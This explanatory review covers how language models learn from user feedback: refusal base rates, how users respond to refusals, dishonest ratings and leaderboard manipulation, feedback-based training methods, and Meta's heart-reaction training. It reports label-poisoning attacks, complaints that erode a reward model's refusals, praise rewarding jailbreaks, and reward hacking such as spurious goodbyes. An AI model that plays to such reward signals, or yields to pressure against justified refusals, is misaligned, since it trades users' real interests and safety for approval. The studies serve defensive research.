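The filter is the same in all three rows. A model that refuses whatever this filter flags would get an almost perfect score on a balanced safety test, but if 1% of its users' requests are harmful, about half of the requests it refuses will be harmless.

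For 95% of the flags to be right when 1% of requests are harmful, the filter could wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,900 harmless requests. That is a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, twenty times lower than before. Even checking that a filter is this accurate takes a lot of data, because in 5,000 harmless test requests it would make only two or three mistakes, too few to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. Logs are the obvious source of test requests, which have to be realistic because a filter that never flags a cake recipe may still flag the nurse's request.

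The mix affects what a model learns as well as how it scores. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a request is harmful = overall odds of harm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given wording is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. The overall odds of harm are 1 to 1 in training data that is half harmful, but 1 to 99 in use if 1% of requests are harmful. So a request that the model has learned to give a 50% chance of being harmful is actually harmful only 1% of the time. A developer can correct for this by rescaling the odds, but only if it knows the real share of harmful requests and the harmful examples are worded as real ones would be. Logs can help estimate that share. Red-teamers' examples may not be worded realistically, because someone doing an assignment may write differently from someone who wants the result.

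A model may still be right to refuse when harm is unlikely. If the chance of harm is 49%, refusing is worthwhile when a missed harmful request does slightly more damage than a needless refusal. At 9%, the miss has to do about 10.5 times as much damage. Helping with a weapon that could kill thousands is easily that much worse than a needless refusal, but telling a rude joke isn't. Because the right threshold depends on the kind of harm, developers need examples labelled by severity, not just as safe or unsafe.

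### How users respond to refusals

*RAW* estimates how much a refusal discourages people from continuing a conversation. It relies on the randomness in a language model's output, because of which the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. In one case, ten conversations opened with the same prompt, and the model refused nine times and answered once. Among people who send near-identical prompts, chance therefore partly determines who gets refused, somewhat as in a randomized experiment.

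The study covers 15 models in LMSYS-Chat-1M and the full version of WildChat's extended release. Some models appear with two groups of conversations, for a total of 19 combinations of model and group. The study uses only English conversations whose opening message had at least a slight moderation score. The outcome is whether the user sent another message after the first reply. Exact duplicates are too rare to support the analysis alone, so the main estimate uses statistical models that predict, from a prompt's content and moderation score, how likely a refusal was and how likely the user was to continue with or without one.

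Thirteen of the combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. The drop was largest for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, at 17.4 points, and was 13.4 and then 9.8 points for the next two versions studied.

Adjusting for content makes a large difference. For the open model Koala-13B, users who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but the estimated effect of the refusal itself was only 3 points and could be zero. People who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the model does. The effect also varied with the users. For GPT-4o, refusals reduced continuation by an estimated 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was an increase of 8.2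 points, though it was far too uncertain to rule out zero. After GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request, so continuing was a poor sign of satisfaction.

The paper states six limits:

- Some unmeasured feature of a prompt could affect both the refusal and the user's next step.
- The estimates apply to risky prompts from these particular users, many of them enthusiasts and testers.
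- All the conversations are in English.
- The LMSYS data lack details needed for some checks, including the randomness settings that users chose.
- Refusals differ in wording and length, and the estimate lumps them together.
- An AI judge decided what counted as a refusal, and a second judge agreed with it on 89% of replies.

The outcome also doesn't distinguish needless refusals from justified ones, which makes training harder. If someone gives up after failing to get help with a crime, the refusal may have worked.

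People can prefer a false answer to a refusal. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 replies to ordinary factual questions. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were infrequent. These refusals admitted ignorance and had nothing to do with safety, but a model trained on such ratings would learn to give false answers instead of admitting ignorance. Voters on Chatbot Arena also mark refusals down, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports slightly more toxicity in prompts whose answers earned praise. Someone other than the person who asked should therefore judge when a model should refuse.

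### False ratings and how to defend against them

The people in those studies gave their honest reactions, but someone who wants to change a model can rate dishonestly, and a product that learns from its users takes ratings from strangers. Employers have more control over paid annotators. Ju and colleagues, for instance, slipped a conversation with a known answer into their crowdworkers' tasks and threw out all the work of anyone who got it wrong.

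A few accounts can have a large influence, because honest ratings on other subjects do little to cancel false ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that 100 dishonest ratings among 10,000 honest ones raised a small model's rate of false multiple-choice answers on the targeted subject from 34% to 73%. The model's open-ended factual answers changed only at much higher volumes. They tested no defences, and commercial systems may have some that outsiders can't see.

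Public leaderboards are similarly vulnerable to dishonest votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated Chatbot Arena and estimated that roughly a thousand such votes could shift a model's rank. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that rankings changed substantially when dishonest voters cast 10% of the votes. At the time of the 2025 study, Arena's operators said they knew of no real attempts at manipulation.

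The same study assessed several defences. Limits on votes per account force a manipulator to obtain more accounts, logins make each account harder to get, and CAPTCHAs add a cost to every vote. However, logins could also change the prompt distribution, since people may ask different things once they are no longer anonymous. A statistical test of voting patterns caught careless manipulators but missed those who otherwise voted like everyone else. Publishing slightly randomised rankings made these easier to catch but the leaderboard less accurate. The study concludes that these defences make manipulation much more expensive but can't prevent it completely.

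One way to protect training data is to judge all of a person's ratings together. Ju and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from 200 labelled examples, about ten per simulated user. Its error rate was 4% with honest users and 31% when half the users reversed most of their labels. The best filter trained models on part of the data, used them to predict the remaining labels, and compared the predictions with the users' labels. It discarded everything from users who disagreed with the predictions too often, and only the conflicting labels from everyone else. This cut the error to 12%, compared with 8% when the researchers removed exactly the dishonest users' data. When everyone was honest, the filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

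Every filter failed against one kind of dishonest user, and most made the error worse. The researchers suggest that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult messages these users sent, so the filters had nothing to compare them with. Red-teamers could supply such examples.

The team also tried a user-level filter on real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot, where crowdworkers had rated 31% of people's messages as poor quality. The filter found these messages more reliably than one that evaluated each message separately, and Meta planned to filter its live data by user, according to *BlenderBot 3* (2022). *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) inferred the correct labels and each rater's reliability at the same time. This method worked even when most raters were dishonest, provided they lied consistently, because a consistent lie still carries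 information. It worked less well when most raters answered at random.

A newer approach tries to limit the effect of false labels without identifying who is lying. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that, in a simplified class of models trained with DPO, reversing a label changes that pair's influence on training by a fixed amount. The amount grows with the difference between the two answers, so a developer can calculate it before training. If at most K labels may be false, the method drops the K pairs whose reversal would affect training most, or gives such pairs less weight. It also discards honest judgements, and its general formula for the worst remaining distortion gives a value no lower than the worst case with no defence. The argument for it is therefore mainly experimental. In the experiments, dropping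 pairs helped most when the false labels were concentrated among the influential pairs. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) instead calculates how robust a simple reward model is to false ratings.

Filters that look for disagreement have a drawback that these tests could hardly reveal, because most of the tests assumed that each message had one correct label, and preferences often don't have one. If 80% of users prefer the flattering answer about the quarrel and a few counsellors consistently choose the other, such a filter could discard the counsellors' choices.

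## What can a model learn from the way users react?

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an assistant's answers. Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as one of these clicks, a heart, or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is an evaluation that developers infer from what a user says or does next. It is far more plentiful, because people who get a poor answer often try again.

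Suppose someone asks for a cover letter, gets 500 words, and types "Shorter, and leave out the part about teamwork." This message shows what was wrong with the letter and roughly what a better one would look like, whereas a thumbs-down would have shown only that something was wrong.

### How often do users react?

Liu, Zhang and Choi, in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort reactions into five kinds, using a scheme from earlier research:

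- rephrasing, where the user puts the same request another way
- correction, where the user explains how to fix the answer
- complaint, where the user only points out that the answer is wrong
- request for clarification, where the user asks for something the answer left out
- praise

Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort WildChat's user messages into similar categories. The last column below leaves out opening requests, which can't be reactions.

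| Kind of message | Share of all user messages | Share of follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% | – |
| New request | 40.40% | 55% |
| Retry with feedback | 26.51% | 36% |
| Retry without feedback | 4.77% | 7% |
| Praise | 1.25% | 2% |

Retries with feedback outnumber praise 21 to 1. They average 272 characters, compared with 725 for opening requests, and they make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. They are probably so common late in conversations partly because satisfied users have already left.

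Other researchers have counted reactions in the same log and got very different numbers. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found negative feedback in 17% of 10,000 sampled follow-ups and positive feedback in 1%. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found dissatisfaction in 9% of 148,715 multi-turn conversations and satisfaction in 4%. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted feedback in 165 of 179 follow-ups. Those conversations were unusually long, with about six user messages each, which explains some of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from different definitions of feedback.

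Researchers disagree on whether some reactions are good or bad. Under the five-part scheme, "What do you mean by transferable skills?" would be a request for clarification, which counts as negative. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as engagement, which counts as positive. Either could be right, since people ask questions both when an answer is unclear and when it interests them.

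Silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not bother to copy an answer, so a missing reaction doesn't show dislike. Users also react to some answers more readily than others. They may complain within a minute about code that won't run, but never about a wrong date in a history essay. A model that learns from complaints will therefore get the most practice on faults that users can see.

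Chang and colleagues looked for signals that users give without typing. They had crowdworkers ask chatbots questions while a website recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. A model given only the text guessed which of two answers a person preferred 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding features from the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. The mouse data was most useful for long answers, because people had to scroll. But the participants were paid and had to state a preference before asking their next question, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users would.

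### Rewriting the answers that users disliked

A complaint identifies a poor answer, but a preference pair also needs a better one. Usually a model writes it.

In WildFeedback, GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise. GPT-4 then summarised what a dissatisfied user seemed to want and wrote a new answer with that summary as an instruction. In the cover letter example, the summary might be "prefers short letters". The new answer became the preferred one in a pair with the answer that had drawn the complaint. Shi and colleagues built 20,281 such pairs. In another version of the dataset, the model in training wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without.

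The researchers trained three small models on the pairs, first by supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then by DPO. For comparison, they trained the same models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rates the answers instead of users. The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The scores are corrected for length because AI judges tend to favour long answers.

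| Model | Before training | WildFeedback, GPT-4's answers | UltraFeedback, GPT-4's answers | WildFeedback, model's own answers | UltraFeedback, model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3% | 34.9% | 32.5% | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3 | 22.9% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7% | 39.4% | 40.6% | 42.6% | 38.3% |

WildFeedback did better in five of the six comparisons, but by at most 4.3 points. Prompts and judgements that involved no user reactions gave most of the same improvement.

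Jin and colleagues tie the signal more closely to the individual. In their approach, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), Llama 3.1 8B not only rewrites answers in line with users' next messages but also sees a short profile of each user. The researchers drop any rewrite that a separate reward model scores below the original, and then filter the remaining pairs for quality. With x for the conversation so far and p for the profile, training tries to increase this quantity for each pair:

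log σ( β log [π(rewrite | x, p) / π₀(rewrite | x, p)] − β log [π(original | x, p) / π₀(original | x, p)] )

Here π is the model's current probability for an answer, π₀ is its probability before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is the usual DPO objective, except that the model's input also includes the profile.

Their other method covers requests that received no feedback. It gives the reward model the profile and has it pick the best and worst of 64 answers.

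In the test of both methods, OpenAI's o3 model read the histories of 100 WildChat users and judged whether each user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original. The comparison included two control models, one trained on rewrites produced without the feedback and the other trained on rewards that ignored the profile.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT's original answers | AlpacaEval 2 |
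|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards without the profile | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards with the profile | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting with feedback raised the win rate by 19.5 points, and rewriting without it by 13.8. So about 70% of the gain didn't depend on what users had said, although their complaints still determined which answers the model rewrote. On AlpacaEval 2, which doesn't judge answers by a particular user's preferences, the feedback added only half a point. Ten people preferred the two trained models' answers to the original Llama's 73% and 74% of the time, but they didn't compare the trained models with the controls.

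*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses neither a stronger writer nor a reward model. It pairs an answer that a real user disliked with a preferred answer that the model in training writes anew each round, so the preferred answers improve as the model does. Two rounds raised the smaller of the paper's two models from 48.7 to 51.1 on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users. A rival method, which used answers that had satisfied real users as the preferred ones, lowered the score to 37.9 with about the same number of examples.

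Training on satisfying answers can make a model worse, probably because the answers are old. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users were often pleased with answers that a newer model can beat. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) reports a similar drop in Qwen3-4B, whose AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9% to 18.9% after it was trained to imitate the answers in WildFeedback's conversations, both good and bad. Old logs can still supply requests and complaints, but their answers are poor examples to imitate.

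### Learning a score from reactions

A rewritten answer helps with the request that drew the complaint. A reward model can also score answers to requests nobody has reacted to. Peng and colleagues trained one, called WildReward, on 186,000 answers from WildChat without preference pairs.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to sort users' follow-ups into five levels of satisfaction. They discarded the neutral follow-ups and numbered the other levels explicit rejection (1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3), and explicit satisfaction (4). These levels have an order, but the step from rejection to correction may not be the same size as the step from engagement to satisfaction.

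Ordinal regression is a method for labels of this kind. For each answer, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that the level is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Training penalises each estimate by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The final score is

score = 1 + P(level > 1) + P(level > 2) + P(level > 3)

Suppose the model gives the 500-word cover letter probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 of being above levels 1, 2 and 3. The letter's score is 1 plus their sum, or 2.4. The user's correction puts the true level at 2, so the letter was above level 1 but not above 2 or 3. The penalty is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.72, and most of it comes from the middle estimate, which was the least certain. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward, the score has a fixed scale, so a developer can compare answers to different requests.

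WildReward did best on tests of accuracy. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which checks whether a reward model can pick the correct answer regardless of style and length, the larger version scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. But on RewardBench, a general test, it scored 86.0% and the best rival scored 95.1%. It was also two points behind the best on a test of predicting human preferences. These results make some sense if users mostly complain about wrong answers and rarely comment on merely dull ones.

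WildReward also worked for training. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when WildReward chose between its answers during training, and to 60.4 when a conventional reward model did. When WildReward ranked a fixed set of answers written beforehand, the average rose only to 58.6.

The most worrying result is that a few hundred user complaints can make a reward model much worse at recognizing when refusal is the right response. Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a harmful request. The researchers relied on gpt-oss-120b to decide which labels to correct, and it found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the examples. When these labels were left uncorrected, the smaller WildReward's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on cases where the model should have refused, and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests it should have answered.

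### Using the follow-up as a hint

When a user objects to an answer, a language model can often already identify what it should have done. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method relies on this ability and needs no labels, rewrites or reward model.

The model evaluates its answer twice, once with only the conversation that came before it and once with the user's next message added as a hint. For each token of the answer, the method calculates

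advantage = log [ P(token | conversation, follow-up) / P(token | conversation) ]

Suppose a user asks for a yes-or-no answer and objects when the model says yes but then adds an explanation. If the model had given the explanation's first word a probability of 60%, and the hint reduces this to 6%, the word's advantage is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes that word less likely. The "yes" keeps roughly the same probability, so training barely changes it. A thumbs-down would apply to the whole answer, including the "yes".

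Formally, training aims to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model without the hint and the same model with it. The researchers call the method self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) because the model learns from itself. If the follow-up has nothing to do with the answer, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and the model changes little. This happened in the researchers' plotted examples when a user asked for an email and then typed a sum.

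The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations and compared each model's scores before and after training. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2, from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following precise instructions, and from 62.5% to 63.3% on a test of knowledge. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The other two models, both versions of Olmo3-7B, improved by less than two points on every test.

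GPT-4 selected WildFeedback's conversations, about 3% of WildChat, because they contained signs of feedback. Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead raised its AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.4 points, about half the gain from WildFeedback, and lowered its score on the hard prompts by 0.6. The benefit is small, but it came from uncleaned conversations.

SDPO also adapted quickly to individual tastes. After training on 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the model gave answers that a judge preferred to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Another language model played both the user and the judge, and it probably expressed the user's preferences more consistently than a person would.

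The researchers acknowledge that SDPO can't distinguish a fair objection from an attempt to corrupt the model. If someone asks for help with a crime, is refused, and types "You didn't answer the question", that hint may make the model less likely to refuse in future. WildReward's team could find such cases and correct their labels. This fix isn't available for SDPO, which doesn't use labels.

### A study in which feedback made models worse

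Liu, Zhang and Choi first tested how well GPT-4o-mini could find feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. It classified 42% of the messages correctly, while calling every message feedback would have been correct for 67%. In a version of the test with separate labels for positive, negative and neutral messages, only 30% of the messages it marked as negative were negative. The two tests imply very different amounts of feedback in the same conversations, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a detector this weak puts many ordinary messages into the training data.

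Other teams report better detection. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other. It scored 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Peng and colleagues checked 200 of gpt-oss-120b's labels and found few errors among the positive and negative ones.

A developer who rewards praised answers would also reward some successful jailbreaks. Liu, Zhang and Choi scored the toxicity of 1,000 prompts that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints, and 1,000 random ones from each of the two public logs. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both logs. The researchers read examples and found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests, sometimes to coax it further. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about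 as common before praise as before complaints, so they didn't explain the complaints.

The training experiments asked whether complaints can direct a model's practice to the places where it fails. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers to 20,000 requests at a time and fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to reproduce them. They compared three sets of answers:

- new answers to random requests
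- new answers to requests whose original answers had drawn complaints, written without seeing the complaint
- new answers to requests of that same kind, written to satisfy the complaint

The tests used MT-Bench's 80 fairly short questions, which people wrote for the purpose, and 500 WildBench questions, which are over five times as long on average. GPT-4 scored the answers.

| Benchmark, model and log | Before training | Random requests | Complaint not shown | Complaint used |
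|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.09 | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench, Vicuna, WildChat | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, LMSYS | 3.09 | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral, WildChat | 3.09 | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna, LMSYS | 26.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| WildBench, Vicuna, WildChat | 26.0 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral, LMSYS | −19.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
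| WildBench, Mistral, WildChat | −19.0 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

On MT-Bench, training on answers that used the complaint beat training on answers to random requests in three of four cases. On WildBench it did worse in all four, by statistically significant margins, and left Vicuna with a lower score than before training. A simpler method that encouraged praised answers and discouraged criticised ones also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

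The researchers suggest that targeted practice may help only with easier questions. They also suggest that WildBench's requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow those requests less closely. The second explanation fits how they built the training data. In the cover letter example, the model would see the original request, which didn't mention length, paired with a short letter that left out teamwork, but it would never see the message that explains why. After many such examples, it might start shortening letters for people who wanted long ones.

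### Why do the studies disagree?

These papers' results conflict less than their headline claims suggest, mainly because the papers use different baselines. Liu, Zhang and Choi make a demanding comparison, between feedback and new answers from the same strong model. Mistral's WildBench score rose from −19.0 before training to at least 31.8 after it, so they could have reported a large gain if they had compared it only with the untrained model. The gains from WildFeedback and SDPO also look largest against the untrained model. When Jin and colleagues applied a stricter test, by rewriting without the feedback, the feedback's contribution shrank to 5.7 points on their own evaluation and 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

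Filtering also matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues gained 23.4 points on their own evaluation and 17.7 on standard benchmarks with their quality filter, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The unfiltered result is fairly close to that of Liu, Zhang and Choi, who used no comparable filter.

The training method probably also matters. Fine-tuning only gives a model answers to imitate, while DPO also gives it answers to avoid. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, DPO did better than fine-tuning on the same preferred answers. DRIFT, which uses DPO, improved scores on WildBench. This suggests that user complaints can help on hard requests under at least some conditions.

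Another possible explanation is faulty judging. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often rated a generic answer above one that suited the user, until they gave it a checklist of what the user wanted. But this can't be the whole explanation. When Liu, Zhang and Choi showed the complaint to the reward model comparing the answers, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher in only 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases.

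### How much of the signal comes from users?

The positive studies all use real conversations, but other sources supply much of what the models learn.

RLHI is the clearest case of user reactions being paired with answers they weren't about, because Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. The user who typed "Shorter" was reacting to a 500-word letter by ChatGPT, but the training data may contain a 150-word letter by Llama in its place. The follow-up would then teach the model to shorten a letter that was already short. Some complaints still fit, because different models often make similar mistakes, and the filter should remove some of those that don't fit. But the filter uses a reward model trained on other preference data, so part of what looks like users' judgement comes from whoever judged that data.

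Their reasoning experiment used a simulated user rather than real users. The team took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed to the faulty step, with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on these conversations raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. This shows that a model can learn from being told where a mistake is. But annotators had found these mistakes, and most people who ask an assistant for help with a hard problem couldn't do that.

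DRIFT's results raise a similar doubt. The method worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had picked the rejected answers, as on real users' complaints. The smaller model gained 4.6% from UltraFeedback and 6.2% from user data, while the larger one gained 7.6% from UltraFeedback and 6.0% from user data. DRIFT may mainly teach a model to prefer its own answers to those of older or weaker models, whether users or GPT-4 rejected them.

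A direct test would be to pair each answer with a random follow-up from another conversation and train again. If the model improved just as much, the users' reactions would have contributed nothing. SDPO suits this test well because it has no rewriter or reward model that could hide the difference.

Despite these doubts, user data does seem to have the benefit of coming from many people, which a small team of annotators would find hard to match. Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from 10 users. Peng and colleagues likewise found that, at the same dataset size, data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

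### Which clicks can a developer trust?

Some products occasionally show users two answers and ask which is better. The user's choice produces a preference pair without anyone having to interpret a message or write a new answer. But nobody pays users to choose carefully, and many may click whichever answer is nearer the cursor. A developer can't check for this with test questions that have known answers, as it could with crowdworkers, because users write their own requests.

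Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate who is paying attention. The two answers come from different models, A and B, one of which is known to be better. Careful users should choose A more often than chance, while careless ones should split evenly. In their model,

P(user picks A) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

where μ is how often careful people prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness. At η = 0 the user is tossing a coin, and at η = 1 the user chooses as a careful person would.

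Nobody can observe η, so the researchers estimate it by expectation-maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model with hidden quantities. In the simplest version, there are just two types of user, attentive and casual:

1. Start with a guess at how common each type is and how attentive each is.
2. For every user, use their clicks to calculate the probability that they are of each type.
3. Update the guesses to fit all the clicks as well as possible, counting each user towards both types in proportion to those probabilities.
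4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

Suppose careful people prefer A 74% of the time and four in five users are attentive. Attentive users have an η of 0.98 and pick A 73.5% of the time, while casual users have an η of 0.2 and pick it 54.8% of the time. Someone who picks A in 36 of 50 comparisons is then 99% likely to be attentive, while someone who picks it in 28 of 50 is only 10% likely to be. The developer keeps the first person's clicks and discards the second's.

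Clicks alone can't determine both μ and η. If users pick A 60% of the time, they may be careful people who find A slightly better (μ = 0.6, η = 1) or careless people faced with an obvious difference (μ = 1, η = 0.2). Cai and Li therefore suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen comparisons to estimate μ, so the method still needs some paid annotation.

Filtering the data to keep only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive improved DPO training in all four main tests. For example, with UltraFeedback's prompts and one mix of users, the trained model beat the original 67% of the time, compared with 63% without the filter. The filter did nothing when both answers came from the same model. A large gap in quality between the answers makes careless users easier to spot, but it also means that one answer is clearly bad, so people would have to put up with poor answers just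 so the developer could check whether they were paying attention.

These experiments simulated users with a reward model for attentive choices and random selection for the rest, so any departure from the majority's choices was due to carelessness. Real people also differ in taste. If A writes longer letters than B, a user who carefully picks the shorter one every time will look just like one who isn't reading. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the request into account. This would help more when people ask for different things than when they ask for the same thing but want different answers.

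A user's attention also varies from one answer to the next. The same person may read a two-line answer carefully and skim a two-page one, so a single attentiveness estimate per user misses this variation. Cai and Li propose that future work estimate attentiveness for each comparison, so that a developer could drop individual clicks instead of whole users.

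## What happens when an assistant is trained on user approval?

A user can read two answers carefully, choose honestly, and still choose the one that serves them worse, as in the quarrel example. Filtering out careless users doesn't solve this, so it matters what a model learns when user approval is the reward.

### Training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on the heart reactions that people leave on replies in the Meta AI chatbot. Users press and hold a reply to pick the heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts because there were still enough to train on, their meaning was clear, and new users who left more of them were more likely to stay.

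The team first built a reward model that predicts hearts. They trained a small Llama model on a million replies, 100,000 with a heart and 900,000 without, to estimate the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten turns of conversation before it. Hearts were therefore 100 times as common in the training data as in real use. With the real proportions, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although people who like a reply usually don't give it a heart.

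Each heart also applies to a single answer, whereas most reward models learn from preference pairs. To see how much this matters, the researchers split up the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data and trained a reward model on single answers labelled good or bad. It ranked answers only 3% less accurately than a model trained on the pairs.

On conversations from after the training period, the heart model scored a reply with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and the team expected it to be useful mainly for tone and style.

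Next, the researchers checked whether the scores predicted what users would do. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot's model, scored each one's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with the change in the rate of heart reactions when Meta tested each version on live users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Ten models is a small sample, but even the low end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.80. A developer could therefore use the score to predict whether a new model will get more hearts. But none of the ten models had been trained on the score, so the result doesn't show that the score stays reliable when a model is trained to raise it.

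The last step was to train a large Llama model on three rewards. Paid annotators' judgements supplied the rewards for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. The third reward, for hearts, had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

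| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The moderate version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive version got 28% more. The paper's intervals for the true gain run from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals are calculated as if every prompt were independent, but one person sends many prompts, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The aggressive version's gain is too big to be explained by that extra uncertainty, but the moderate version's gain might not be.

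The replies became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in casual chat and companionship, role-play, and relationship support.

### What did the extra hearts cost?

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little because a reward of this kind has no natural zero, but the gaps between scores can be converted into preference rates. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time (a gap of 0.25) and to the moderate version's about 52% of the time (a gap of 0.07). So by the annotators' standards, the aggressive version was noticeably less helpful than the baseline, and the moderate version barely so.

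The safety result is harder to interpret. Unsafe answers rose by about 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, so tripling the weight on hearts did not add to the increase. One likely cause of the increase is that the heart model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The team tried to filter out such cases with a small safety classifier, but this barely helped, so they left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. That seems to have mostly worked, but a developer who trained on hearts alone would not have the safety reward.

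People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The heart model learned this correlation, and as a strange side effect, the assistant began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly wished them well and said goodbye. In another case, a user greeted the assistant, and the high-scoring reply thanked them for the chat and wished them a wonderful day. The two heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

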